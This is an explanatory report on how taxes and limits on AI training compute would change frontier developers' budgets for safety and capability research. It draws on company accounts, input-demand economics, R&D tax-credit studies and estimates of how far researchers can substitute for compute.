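# How taxes and limits on AI training compute affect research funding for safety and capabilities

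## Compute rules and the money behind AI research

Training compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train an AI model. Companies need a great deal of it to build frontier models, the most capable AI models, so many proposals to slow AI development would raise its price or restrict its supply. A compute levy is a tax or charge that raises the price developers pay for computing power. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power a developer may use for a stated purpose.

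Developers use the same chips for two kinds of research. Capability research aims to make models more capable, and it includes training runs and the experiments behind them. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) and tests for dangerous behaviour. A rule that makes compute more expensive or scarcer could reduce funding for both kinds of research, or it could shift some funding from capability research to safety research.

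Some recent proposals depend on the second outcome. Gan (2026) describes two of them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wants the industry to use the time gained from a slowdown for safety research. Higher chip prices alone would not achieve either goal. No study measures the full effect of compute taxes or limits on research funding, so an answer has to combine company accounts, economic models and evidence from other taxes.

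### What each rule acts on

The rules under discussion take six forms, and they reach different parts of a developer's business.

- A levy on chips owned charges whoever holds AI chips, whatever the chips do. Frontier developers rent much of their compute, so a cloud company would often pay first and pass the cost on in its rental prices. OpenAI, for instance, owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry. The levy would also reach far beyond the frontier: Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta, which together own about a third of it, also run cloud services and recommender systems on their chips.
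- A levy on compute used for training charges for computation and not for hardware. How much research it reaches depends on whether the law counts only the run that produces a released model or also the experiments before it.
- A charge on tokens sold falls on the service to customers. Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, and many customers pay by the token. Research bears this charge only when the developer has less revenue left to spend on it.
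- A cap on training runs forbids any single run above a set amount of compute.
- A cap on all research compute limits the sum of training, experiments and other research work. An inspector then has to tell research from service to customers. Cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference (the running of a finished model), as Gan notes, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.
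- A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, by law, by agreement or by a company's own choice. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, for example, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). A slowdown by itself sets no price, and it leaves the developer holding compute and staff that it has already paid for.

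A cap on training runs covers much less spending than a cap on all research compute. Before the final run that produces a named model, a developer runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final runs at three companies. They divided the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic utilisation, then multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. They compared the total with the company's spending on research compute.

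Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending of about $5 billion in 2024. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. These estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Still, a levy or cap on final runs alone would apply to roughly a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending, and a developer could continue the rest. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

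Some of these instruments would also miss the inference compute used in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compute for training, compute for experiments, and inference compute, which AI systems use to do research themselves. The last kind is no longer small. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). A levy on training would miss their compute, because running an agent is inference. A charge on tokens sold would miss it too, because Anthropic doesn't sell those tokens. Only a levy on chips or a cap on all research compute would cover it, unless the law defined training unusually broadly.

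### Budgets, resources and results

News about AI spending tends to conflate three quantities that a levy can change by different amounts, and even in different directions. The gross research budget is everything a developer spends on research, including any levy. Net research resources are the compute and staff time that this budget buys, valued at pre-levy prices. Research results are the more capable or safer models that the research produces.

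A levy on compute can cut the resources available for research even when reported research spending rises. Suppose a developer spends $70 million of a $100 million research budget on compute and $30 million on staff, and a levy adds 25% to the price of compute. If the developer keeps both sums the same, $14 million goes to the government and its research resources, net of the levy, fall to $86 million. If it raises compute spending to $75 million, its gross budget grows by 5% to $105 million, but its net resources are still only $90 million, 10% less than before the levy.

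Cutting research compute slows progress less than proportionally, because research has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, capability F advances at the pace φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is the developer's stock of compute, x is the share of it used for capability research, and φ(F) is the boost that better models give to research. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its earlier level. In a scenario that takes 18 months at full speed, this delays the end by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months with a fixed stock of compute, but the stock doubles every six months, so the slowed developer does its later work with more chips.

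In the model, safety research responds even less to dedicated compute. Half of what a developer learns about safety requires no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share raises total safety learning by about a fifth. Gan assumes these responses rather than estimating them. The model also contains no prices, so it covers how resources affect research results but not how a levy affects a budget.

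### Who pays for frontier research

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, gives the fullest public accounts of any frontier developer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes compute as the company's biggest expense. *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026. The table gives the breakdown from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The rows marked as estimates are the outlet's own.

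| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to its Claude models, at most (estimate) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

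Gan uses these accounts to state that serving paying customers takes "at most 27–38%" of Anthropic's compute spending. The 38% is for the full year 2025 and the 27% is for the first half of 2026, so the range reflects a fall over time, not uncertainty about a single number. Both are upper bounds because the calculation counts Anthropic's entire cost of revenue as compute. The rest, at least 62% in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and free Claude users.

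At OpenAI, by contrast, research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates collected by Gan. Because the two companies moved in opposite directions within two years, no split can be called normal for the industry.

Staff costs are harder to find. In *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies* (February 2026), Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate its 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else combined. Their $6.8 billion total for compute was within 10% of the $7.3 billion later given in the prospectus, which supports their method. They list staff costs separately only for the two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff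 and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year.

Small developers spend roughly two to three times as much on compute as on wages, but no comparable ratio is available for a large developer. The small developers' wage figures cover all staff, including salespeople. Cunningham and colleagues consider the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and inference one of the biggest unknowns in the field. Any estimate of a levy's effect depends on this split, because the levy falls directly only on compute.

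Research funding has also shifted from investors to customers. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference. Hindustan Times reported that the company's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million on $16.3 billion of revenue. Customers were by then paying for nearly all of its research. A charge on tokens sold would therefore now draw on the main source of research money, which was a minor source in early 2025.

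Anthropic cannot adjust its compute bill quickly. It has signed roughly $450 billion of non-cancellable cloud agreements that run over the next seven to ten years, according to Asianet Newsable. A levy on the cloud companies' chips could raise the prices in those agreements, depending on their terms.

### How much goes to safety

Gan's 6% figure for safety work comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post on how the company measures AI's work in its research, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of compute. Soni reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, and that the share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week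 to 13–20 July. The company calls its figures conservative because compute that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Gan adds that the compute was labelled on a best-effort basis.

Safety's share of research compute is easy to confuse with its share of all compute. During one week in July, safety received 6% of Anthropic's research compute, which is about 4% of the company's total compute if research takes roughly two thirds to three quarters of it. Gan's reference scenario gives safety 5% of all compute and capability research 50%, so safety gets about 9% of research compute, one and a half times its share at Anthropic that week.

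Six per cent of the at least $5.93 billion that went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $350 million. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to spending from a different period, and because internal use includes work that is not research. It also leaves out safety researchers' wages. It therefore gives only an order of magnitude for one developer, hundreds of millions of dollars in half a year.

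Figures for safety research are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the term is loosely defined. Ghaffary described the same 6% to 12% as "safety monitoring", which would usually mean watching models at work rather than studying how to make them safe. Anthropic screens every action of its internal agents before they carry it out, and an accountant could book the compute for that screening as safety research or as an ordinary running cost. Much alignment work also makes models both safer and easier to sell, because they follow instructions more reliably.

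In Gan's model, this ambiguity matters more than doubt about how well safety research works. A regulator must choose fixed shares of compute before learning which of 13 possible versions of safety research is the true one. In one of the main cases, the regulator's choice does worse than a fully informed one by up to 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove that whole loss, while knowing whether safety work is weak would remove none of it. Safety work that also advances capability causes less delay, so the regulator could have given it more compute. A tax law that exempted safety research would make the ambiguity worse, since every developer would gain from labelling its mixed projects as safety.

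Research money comes from developers, philanthropic donors and governments. Donors make grants to universities, non-profit groups and independent researchers, and governments pay for public institutes and research programmes. Anthropic's share of compute cannot be added to these grants and budgets, because it is not a sum of money and omits staff. A compute rule also affects the three differently. An academic group that rents chips pays a higher price after a levy unless the law exempts it, but a cap on very large training runs does not affect its work. Most interpretability work on small models would fall far below such a cap. Some donors are financially exposed to compute rules because they hold shares in AI companies.

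### Three ways to fix a safety budget

When research as a whole shrinks, safety research can lose or gain, depending on how its funder sets its budget. The budget can be a share of all research spending, a fixed sum, or whatever is left after other spending.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research resources and puts 6 into safety and 94 into capability research. The table shows two cases: a levy that reduces the total to 97 units, and a cap that leaves the total at 100 but limits capability research to 84.

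| How the developer sets the safety budget | Before | Resources fall to 97 | Cap holds capability research to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of all research | 6 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| A fixed sum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| What is left over | 6 | 3 | up to 16 |

Under the leftover rule, a 3% fall in resources halves safety research, because the developer gives capability research its 94 units first. Under the same rule, the cap nearly triples safety research. With a fixed share, the cap instead shrinks total research to about 89 units and safety research along with it, and the developer uses the other 10 or 11 units outside research. The last cell is marked "up to" because customers may have a claim on the leftovers.

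A fixed sum protects safety research only if the developer adjusts it for higher costs. Under the 25% levy from the earlier example, with the same mix of compute and staff, a $6 million safety budget buys what $5.16 million bought before.

Most public commitments so far are expressed as shares. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and the AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research is a share of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge was therefore in effect a fixed amount of compute, and each later purchase of chips made it a smaller share of OpenAI's total. Gan points out that the White House accord signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research.

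Anthropic uses a single pool of compute for all its workloads and does not disclose how it divides the pool among them, according to Tom's Hardware. Its customers also reportedly want more compute than Anthropic has. Safety research therefore competes for compute with paying customers as well as with capability research, and if a rule frees compute from one of these uses, either of the others could receive it.

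Gan mainly asks whether a regulator should take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. He compares how much each option reduces catastrophe risk per unit of service that customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service at once. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers. In the baseline scenario, taking compute from customers is better by this measure if they can use those freed chips immediately. Taking it from capability research becomes better when research uses more than 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken from a large research share causes less delay.

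Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan places the company beyond that point, with at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% overstates capability research, as Gan partly concedes. Subtracting the upper estimate for free access to Claude, and then 6% of the remainder for safety work, leaves about 62%, which is just below that point and still includes internal use. Gan's conclusion may be right for Anthropic, but the published accounts are not detailed enough to establish it.

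## How a levy on compute changes one laboratory's research budget

A levy on compute raises the price of compute but not the price of the other research input, researchers' time. A laboratory can respond by doing less research, by replacing some compute with staff, or both. Economists separate these responses with the Hicks–Marshall theory of input demand, which they mostly use to study how wages affect employment. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out the theory for a firm that combines labour and capital. The same algebra applies when the price of compute rises.

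The derivation holds wages and the pre-levy price of chips fixed. A levy on a whole industry would probably change both, so the results describe one laboratory's response rather than the final outcome. They also assume that the levy covers all research compute, including experiments, and that the laboratory has had time to adjust.

### Compute and researchers in one formula

Let K be the compute that a laboratory uses for research, L the researchers' time, and Q the amount of research it gets done. The constant-elasticity production function connects them:

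Q = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Research is a kind of weighted average of the two inputs, with γ as the weight on compute, and doubling both inputs doubles the research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. When σ is near 0, each researcher needs a set amount of compute, and extra staff without extra compute add almost nothing. When σ is 1, the laboratory spends the same fraction of its budget on compute whatever compute costs. When σ is well above 1, the laboratory can easily replace either input with the other.

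*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits this function to four AI laboratories and estimates σ at 2.58 in one version of the model and close to zero in another. The examples below therefore use both a high value of 2.5 and a low value of 0.3.

A laboratory that wants its research as cheaply as possible chooses the ratio

K/L = [γw / ((1−γ)r)]^σ

where r is the price of compute and w is the wage. If the wage stays fixed and compute becomes 1% dearer, the laboratory uses about σ% less compute per researcher.

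### From the price of compute to the research budget

Suppose a levy raises the price of compute by a small fraction τ, and compute makes up a share s of the laboratory's research costs.

1. The cost of a unit of research rises by sτ. If compute makes up 70% of costs, a 10% levy makes research 7% dearer. Switching towards staff saves almost nothing at first, because the laboratory was already using the cheapest mix. (Economists know this result as Shephard's lemma.)
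2. The laboratory does less research. The cost response, η, is the percentage by which research falls when its unit cost rises by 1%, so research falls by sητ.
3. The laboratory changes its mix of inputs. Compute per researcher falls by στ. For any given amount of research, this means (1−s)στ less compute and sστ more researchers' time.

Adding the last two steps gives the change in each input, and the budget follows from the inputs.

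| Quantity | Proportional change |
|---|---|
| Compute | −[(1−s)σ + sη]τ |
| Researchers | s(σ−η)τ |
| Net research resources | −sητ |
| Gross research budget | s(1−η)τ |

The formula for net research resources does not contain σ, because the substitution terms for compute and researchers cancel when weighted by cost shares. The gross budget is the unit cost times the amount of research. The levy raises the unit cost by sτ and lowers the amount of research by sητ, so the gross budget changes by sτ − sητ. This exceeds the net change by sτ, which is the levy payment.

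The formula for compute replaces labour with compute in Hamermesh's formula, which economists nickname the "fundamental law of factor demand" (Angrist, 2017, *Notes on Labor Demand*). In the textbook version, η describes how customers respond to the price of the firm's product. A laboratory doesn't sell its research separately, so here η describes how its managers and funders respond when research becomes more expensive. η is 0 if the laboratory completes its research plan at any price, and 1 if it spends a fixed sum. If η is above 1, the laboratory spends less in total, perhaps because some projects no longer justify their cost.

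### A worked example

This example illustrates the formulas and does not forecast any company's response. A laboratory has a research budget of $100 million and spends 70% of it on compute, which is close to the share at MiniMax and Z.ai. The cost response is 1.5 and the levy is 10%.

| | Before the levy | After, σ = 0.3 | After, σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, at pre-levy prices | $70m | $62.0m (−11.4%) | $57.4m (−18%) |
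| Researchers | $30m | $27.5m (−8.4%) | $32.1m (+7%) |
| Net research resources | $100m | $89.5m (−10.5%) | $89.5m (−10.5%) |
| Gross research budget | $100m | $96.5m (−3.5%) | $96.5m (−3.5%) |

Under a small levy, how much the laboratory's total research falls depends on how strongly it cuts research as costs rise (η). How easily it can replace compute with researchers (σ) determines which input it cuts. The laboratory hires more researchers only if σ is greater than η. Staff numbers are a poor guide to the levy's effect. With σ at 2.5, the laboratory employs 7% more researchers but does about a tenth less research.

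The levy's effect also depends on compute's share of the budget, which outsiders rarely know for a large developer. The same levy reduces net resources by 7.5% at a share of 50%, and by 13.5% at 90%. A larger cost share makes demand for an input more responsive only when η exceeds σ, as Angrist points out. If σ is 0.3, a laboratory with a 90% compute share reduces its compute by 13.8%, compared with 9% for one with a 50% share. If σ is 2.5, the laboratory with the 90% share makes the smaller reduction (16% against 20%), because it starts with too few researchers to replace much of its compute.

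These formulas are exact only for very small levies. Solving the full model for a 10% levy shows net resources falling by 9.6% when σ is 0.3 and by 9.1% when σ is 2.5, while the gross budget falls by 3.3% and 3.2% respectively. The formulas' errors are tolerable at 10% but grow quickly as the levy rises.

### Why substitution matters more under a large levy

If a levy doubles the price of compute, the small-levy formula puts the loss of net resources at 105%, which is impossible. The formula fails because it treats compute's share of costs as constant. In the full model, the share after a levy is

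s′ = s / [s + (1−s)(1+τ)^(σ−1)]

When σ is below 1, the laboratory can't do without compute, so compute takes up a larger share of its budget as the price rises, and each further increase in the levy applies to a larger part of its costs. When σ is above 1, the laboratory moves spending from compute to staff, and compute's share shrinks. The table shows the model's results for a 100% levy with the same starting budget and the same cost response of 1.5.

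| σ | Compute's share of costs after the levy | Unit cost of research | Compute | Researchers | Gross budget | Net resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | +68% | −56% | −46% | −23% | −53% |
| 1 | 70% | +62% | −61% | −22% | −22% | −49% |
| 2.5 | 45% | +49% | −74% | +49% | −18% | −37% |

A laboratory that can replace compute with people keeps 63% of its research resources, compared with 47% for one that can't. The difference in research done is smaller, with a fall of 45% when σ is 2.5 and 54% when it is 0.3, because a laboratory with many researchers and few chips gets less from each dollar of inputs than it did with its original mix.

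The assumption of a constant cost share is a known weakness of the theory. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, argued that Hicks's original derivation contained a mistake. A later version of the paper traces the mistake to the assumption that cost shares are constant and do not depend on σ. With their correction, Marshall's first rule, that demand for an input responds more to its price when substitution is easier, no longer holds in general. Their objection has little effect on the 10% example, which takes the 70% share as a measured starting point, but it matters when the simple formula is extended to a levy large enough to change the share.

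### Covering or exempting safety research

Suppose the laboratory spends $94 million of the same $100 million on capability research and $6 million on a safety programme. Suppose also that the safety programme spends 40% of its money, or $2.4 million, on compute, and that capability research spends about 72%. The 40% is an assumption because Anthropic's published figure for safety leaves out wages.

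A 10% levy on all research compute makes capability research 7.2% more expensive and safety research 4% more expensive. If the law exempts safety research, the cost of that research doesn't change. The exemption hardly affects the laboratory's total budget, which falls by 3.4% with the exemption and 3.5% without it. The effect on safety research then depends on how the laboratory sets its safety budget.

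| How the laboratory sets the safety budget | Safety research if the levy covers it | Safety research if the law exempts it |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of all research spending | −7.5% | −3.4% |
| A fixed $6 million | −4% | no change |
| What is left after $94 million for capability research | about −60% | about −56% |

The exemption saves the laboratory $240,000 and preserves at most roughly four percentage points of safety research. The budget rule matters far more. Under the leftover rule, safety research loses more than half its money with or without the exemption. If the laboratory protects its capability programme in full, and not only the $94 million, nothing would remain for safety, because the programme would cost $100.8 million after the levy, more than the whole budget.

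An exemption for safety research is worth more when the levy is large and when the research needs a lot of compute, as experiments on frontier models do. If the levy doubles the price of compute, a fixed $6 million buys between 18% and 27% less safety research without an exemption, depending on σ.

A manager might also shift some money towards safety research because, even without an exemption, the levy raises the cost of capability research by about three percentage points more. The fixed 6% share in the budget rules allows for only a limited shift, the one a manager would choose if the elasticity of substitution between safety and capability research were exactly 1. That elasticity is probably low where a company needs safety work to release a product, and higher where two teams compete for the same general research money.

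When a tax law favours spending labelled as research over other spending, some companies reclassify ordinary spending as research. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study which found that about 30% of the extra research that companies in China reported after a tax change was relabelled spending. *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (Hall and van Reenen, 1999) reports from a government study that the United States tax authority audited almost 80% of returns that claimed the research credit and reduced the credits by about 20% on average.

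A safety exemption would create the same incentive. If the example laboratory relabelled a tenth of its capability compute as safety compute, it would save about $680,000, nearly three times what the exemption would save it on its real safety work. It would also appear to spend much more on safety than before.

### What tax credits reveal about the cost response

The gross budget rises if η is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. Economists have estimated something close to η for decades by studying how companies respond to tax credits for research. A credit lowers the after-tax cost of a unit of research, which economists call its user cost. They compare countries, years or firms with different user costs to estimate how much research changes when user cost changes by 1%. These estimates concern the cost of research as a whole, so a 10% levy on compute counts as a 7% rise in user cost at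 a laboratory with a 70% compute share.

Hall and van Reenen reviewed the early studies and called an elasticity of about 1 "a good ballpark figure". They found that companies respond little at first and more over time. Research projects have large adjustment costs and sunk costs, so even a permanent change in cost takes years to have its full effect, and a temporary change may have very little effect. A levy that a laboratory expects the next government to repeal would reduce research by less than η implies.

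Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, measured how quickly companies' research spending responded to changes in the user cost of research in nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. They controlled for output, lasting differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. To separate the effect of tax from that of the business cycle, they relied on changes in user cost that came from tax rules. They estimated that a 10% rise in user cost reduced research spending by about 1.4% in the same year and about 10% in the long run, with only about half of the long-run response arriving within five years.

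Companies may not respond equally to a tax credit, which makes research cheaper, and a levy, which makes it more expensive. Bloom and colleagues report one case in which the cost rose sharply. When Canada revised its tax credit in 1983, the user cost of research rose by 37%, and research spending relative to output fell by 12%. Their model had predicted a fall of about 10%. One episode is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that companies resist cutting research spending when costs rise.

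Studies of individual firms usually find larger responses. In 2008 the British government doubled the size limits below which a company could claim its more generous research tax relief. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit of €86 million in assets with companies just above it. Research spending more than doubled in the companies below the limit, and they could rule out an elasticity under 1.1. But their central estimate rose from about 2.6 in the 2016 version of the paper to 4.1 in the 2023 version. Guceri and Liu (2017) used British tax records and a different method, and estimated an elasticity of about 1.6, close to the 1.5 in the worked example.

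Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large response to companies that are short of money and can't easily borrow for research. Such companies use a tax credit to fund projects they already wanted to do, so the British estimates are a poor guide to companies that can raise billions of dollars.

*How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) provides the estimates closest to a frontier developer's position. It uses company data from 19 countries between 2000 and 2021 and puts the overall elasticity at about 0.5. The elasticity was above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that do relatively little research, but essentially zero for large firms that do a great deal. Large firms also adjusted more slowly, but allowing for this did not remove the difference. One likely explanation is that large firms have easier access to credit. Another is that a company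 whose main business is research can't easily replace its own work with technology bought from others.

Applied to the example laboratory and its 10% levy, these estimates give very different results.

| η | Gross budget | Net resources | Researchers, σ = 0.3 | Researchers, σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (large, research-intensive firms) | +7% | no change | +2.1% | +17.5% |
| 0.5 (average across 19 countries) | +3.5% | −3.5% | −1.4% | +14% |
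| 1 (early reviews) | no change | −7% | −4.9% | +10.5% |
| 1.5 (near the estimate from British tax records) | −3.5% | −10.5% | −8.4% | +7% |

If frontier developers respond as other large, research-intensive firms do, the levy would raise the cost of research without much reducing the amount they do. Reported research spending would rise by 7%, and the entire increase would be tax. To slow capability research, a government would then need a far higher levy than one calculated with η at 1.5.

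### Why frontier laboratories may respond differently

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for frontier AI developers, whose funding, contracts and competition are unusual. Research also makes up far more of their costs. Bloom and colleagues hold output constant, which causes little error for ordinary companies because research is about 2% of their total costs. By Epoch AI's estimate, research compute alone accounted for 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. A levy on such a large expense could force a company to raise its prices and grow more slowly, and the lost revenue would reduce research further. Hall and van Reenen also expected estimates that hold output constant to miss part of the effect. For this reason, η could be higher at a frontier laboratory than at the large firms that Appelt and colleagues studied.

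Investors can raise or lower η. If they put in a fixed sum, the whole levy comes out of research and η is 1. If they expect enormous profits from better models, they may put in extra money to cover the levy, and η is close to 0. If the levy persuades them that profits will be smaller or later, they may put in less, and η rises above 1. A company that pays for research from its own revenue, as Anthropic nearly did in the first half of 2026, depends less on investors' expectations.

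Multi-year compute contracts lower η in the short run and change who bears the cost of the levy. Suppose the example laboratory has committed to buying all $70 million of its compute, its supplier passes on the 10% levy, and its budget stays at $100 million. The levy takes $7 million. Since the laboratory can't buy less compute, the money for researchers falls from $30 million to $23 million, a drop of 23%. With easy substitution, the cut would fall on compute instead. A laboratory with paying customers can move contracted compute from research to serving them and use the income to keep its staff. Anthropic has long cloud agreements, so this case is more than theoretical.

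A fast-growing company is less constrained by its contracts because it can adjust by signing fewer new ones. Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At that pace, a 10.5% cut in resources sets a laboratory back by about a month. Its research would keep growing after the levy, so an outside observer could easily miss the effect. The delay at companies that revise their plans this quickly may also be much shorter than the five years Bloom and colleagues found among manufacturers.

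Competition for first place probably lowers η as well. If most of the profit goes to whichever company has the best model, a small cut in research can cost a laboratory far more than the levy does, so it has reason to pay the levy and maintain its research. How strongly this holds depends on whether its rivals pay the same levy and how they react. But a laboratory that expects to fall too far behind may abandon frontier research altogether, so a levy could end a weaker laboratory's research while barely affecting a leading one's. A constant η can't describe the decision to stop, and Hall and van Reenen suggest modelling whether a company does research separately from how much it does.

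## Whether researchers can replace compute

The worked examples above used two values of σ, 0.3 and 2.5, which lead to opposite predictions about hiring. Both come from a single study by Whitfill and Wu, the first to estimate σ for frontier AI research. Nobody knows whether research depends on compute as such or on experiments close in size to the best current models.

### How prices reveal the elasticity

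Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, although the listed years add up to only 25.

The method starts from the cost-minimising ratio of compute to researchers in the previous section. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

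ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line is σ. Each laboratory gets its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within a laboratory over time and excludes lasting differences between laboratories.

Only some of these quantities come from company records. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Financial statements give DeepMind's and OpenAI's wages for some years, and the study fills the gaps from job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each laboratory probably used, adjusted for their speed. The study has no figures for research compute, so it assumes that this was a third of Epoch AI's estimate of training compute for every laboratory in every year, because a press report gave this ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

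The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster. The first version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a laboratory to use about 380 times as much compute per researcher.

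### Why the same data also give an answer near zero

A method that improves a small model may fail on a large one. If so, a laboratory that trains larger models also needs larger experiments. The second version of the model replaces compute with N, the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run:

N = xK/T

T is the laboratory's training compute, and x measures how far it can shrink an experiment and still learn something about the full-sized model. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With N as the input, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

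A hypothetical example shows how the answer can reverse. Suppose over several years the price of compute falls by 90%, wages double, training runs become 1,000 times larger and the number of researchers doubles. Research compute stays at a third of training compute, so it also grows 1,000-fold.

| | Compute as the input | Frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to a twentieth | rises 50-fold |
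| Amount per researcher | rises 500-fold | halves |
| Implied σ | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Computation became cheap, and the laboratory used far more of it. If the input is measured in frontier experiments instead, it became 50 times more expensive, yet the laboratory only halved its use per researcher. The results differ entirely because the second measure assumes that a useful experiment grows in proportion to the frontier model.

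An assumption halfway between these two is that experiments grow only with the square root of training compute. Each experiment in the example then becomes 58% more expensive relative to wages, yet the laboratory runs 16 times as many per researcher. If σ were positive and only prices had changed, the laboratory would run fewer experiments per researcher, so no positive σ fits the example. Something besides prices must have driven the growth of compute, and the obvious candidates are investors' money and the discovery that larger models work better.

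The second estimate is also less informative about compute than it seems. Because the study sets research compute at a third of training compute, N changes between years only if x does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". The regression also controls for training compute, so only headcount can vary in K/L. It therefore tests whether laboratories with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. The study found no sign that they did, but it had only 27 observations.

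The one-third ratio is doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which implies that the rest was about nine times as large as the final runs, not a third as large. The regression's constant term absorbs the error if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, but a changing ratio would bias both estimates.

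Whitfill and Wu reran both versions in several ways. The table gives the estimates of σ with their standard errors.

| | Compute as the input | Frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
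| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as similar in every case. That is fair for the second column but overstates the similarity in the first, where one change to the price series lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. After a compute tax, a laboratory with a cost response of 1.5 would hire researchers if σ were 2.58 but dismiss some if it were 0.89.

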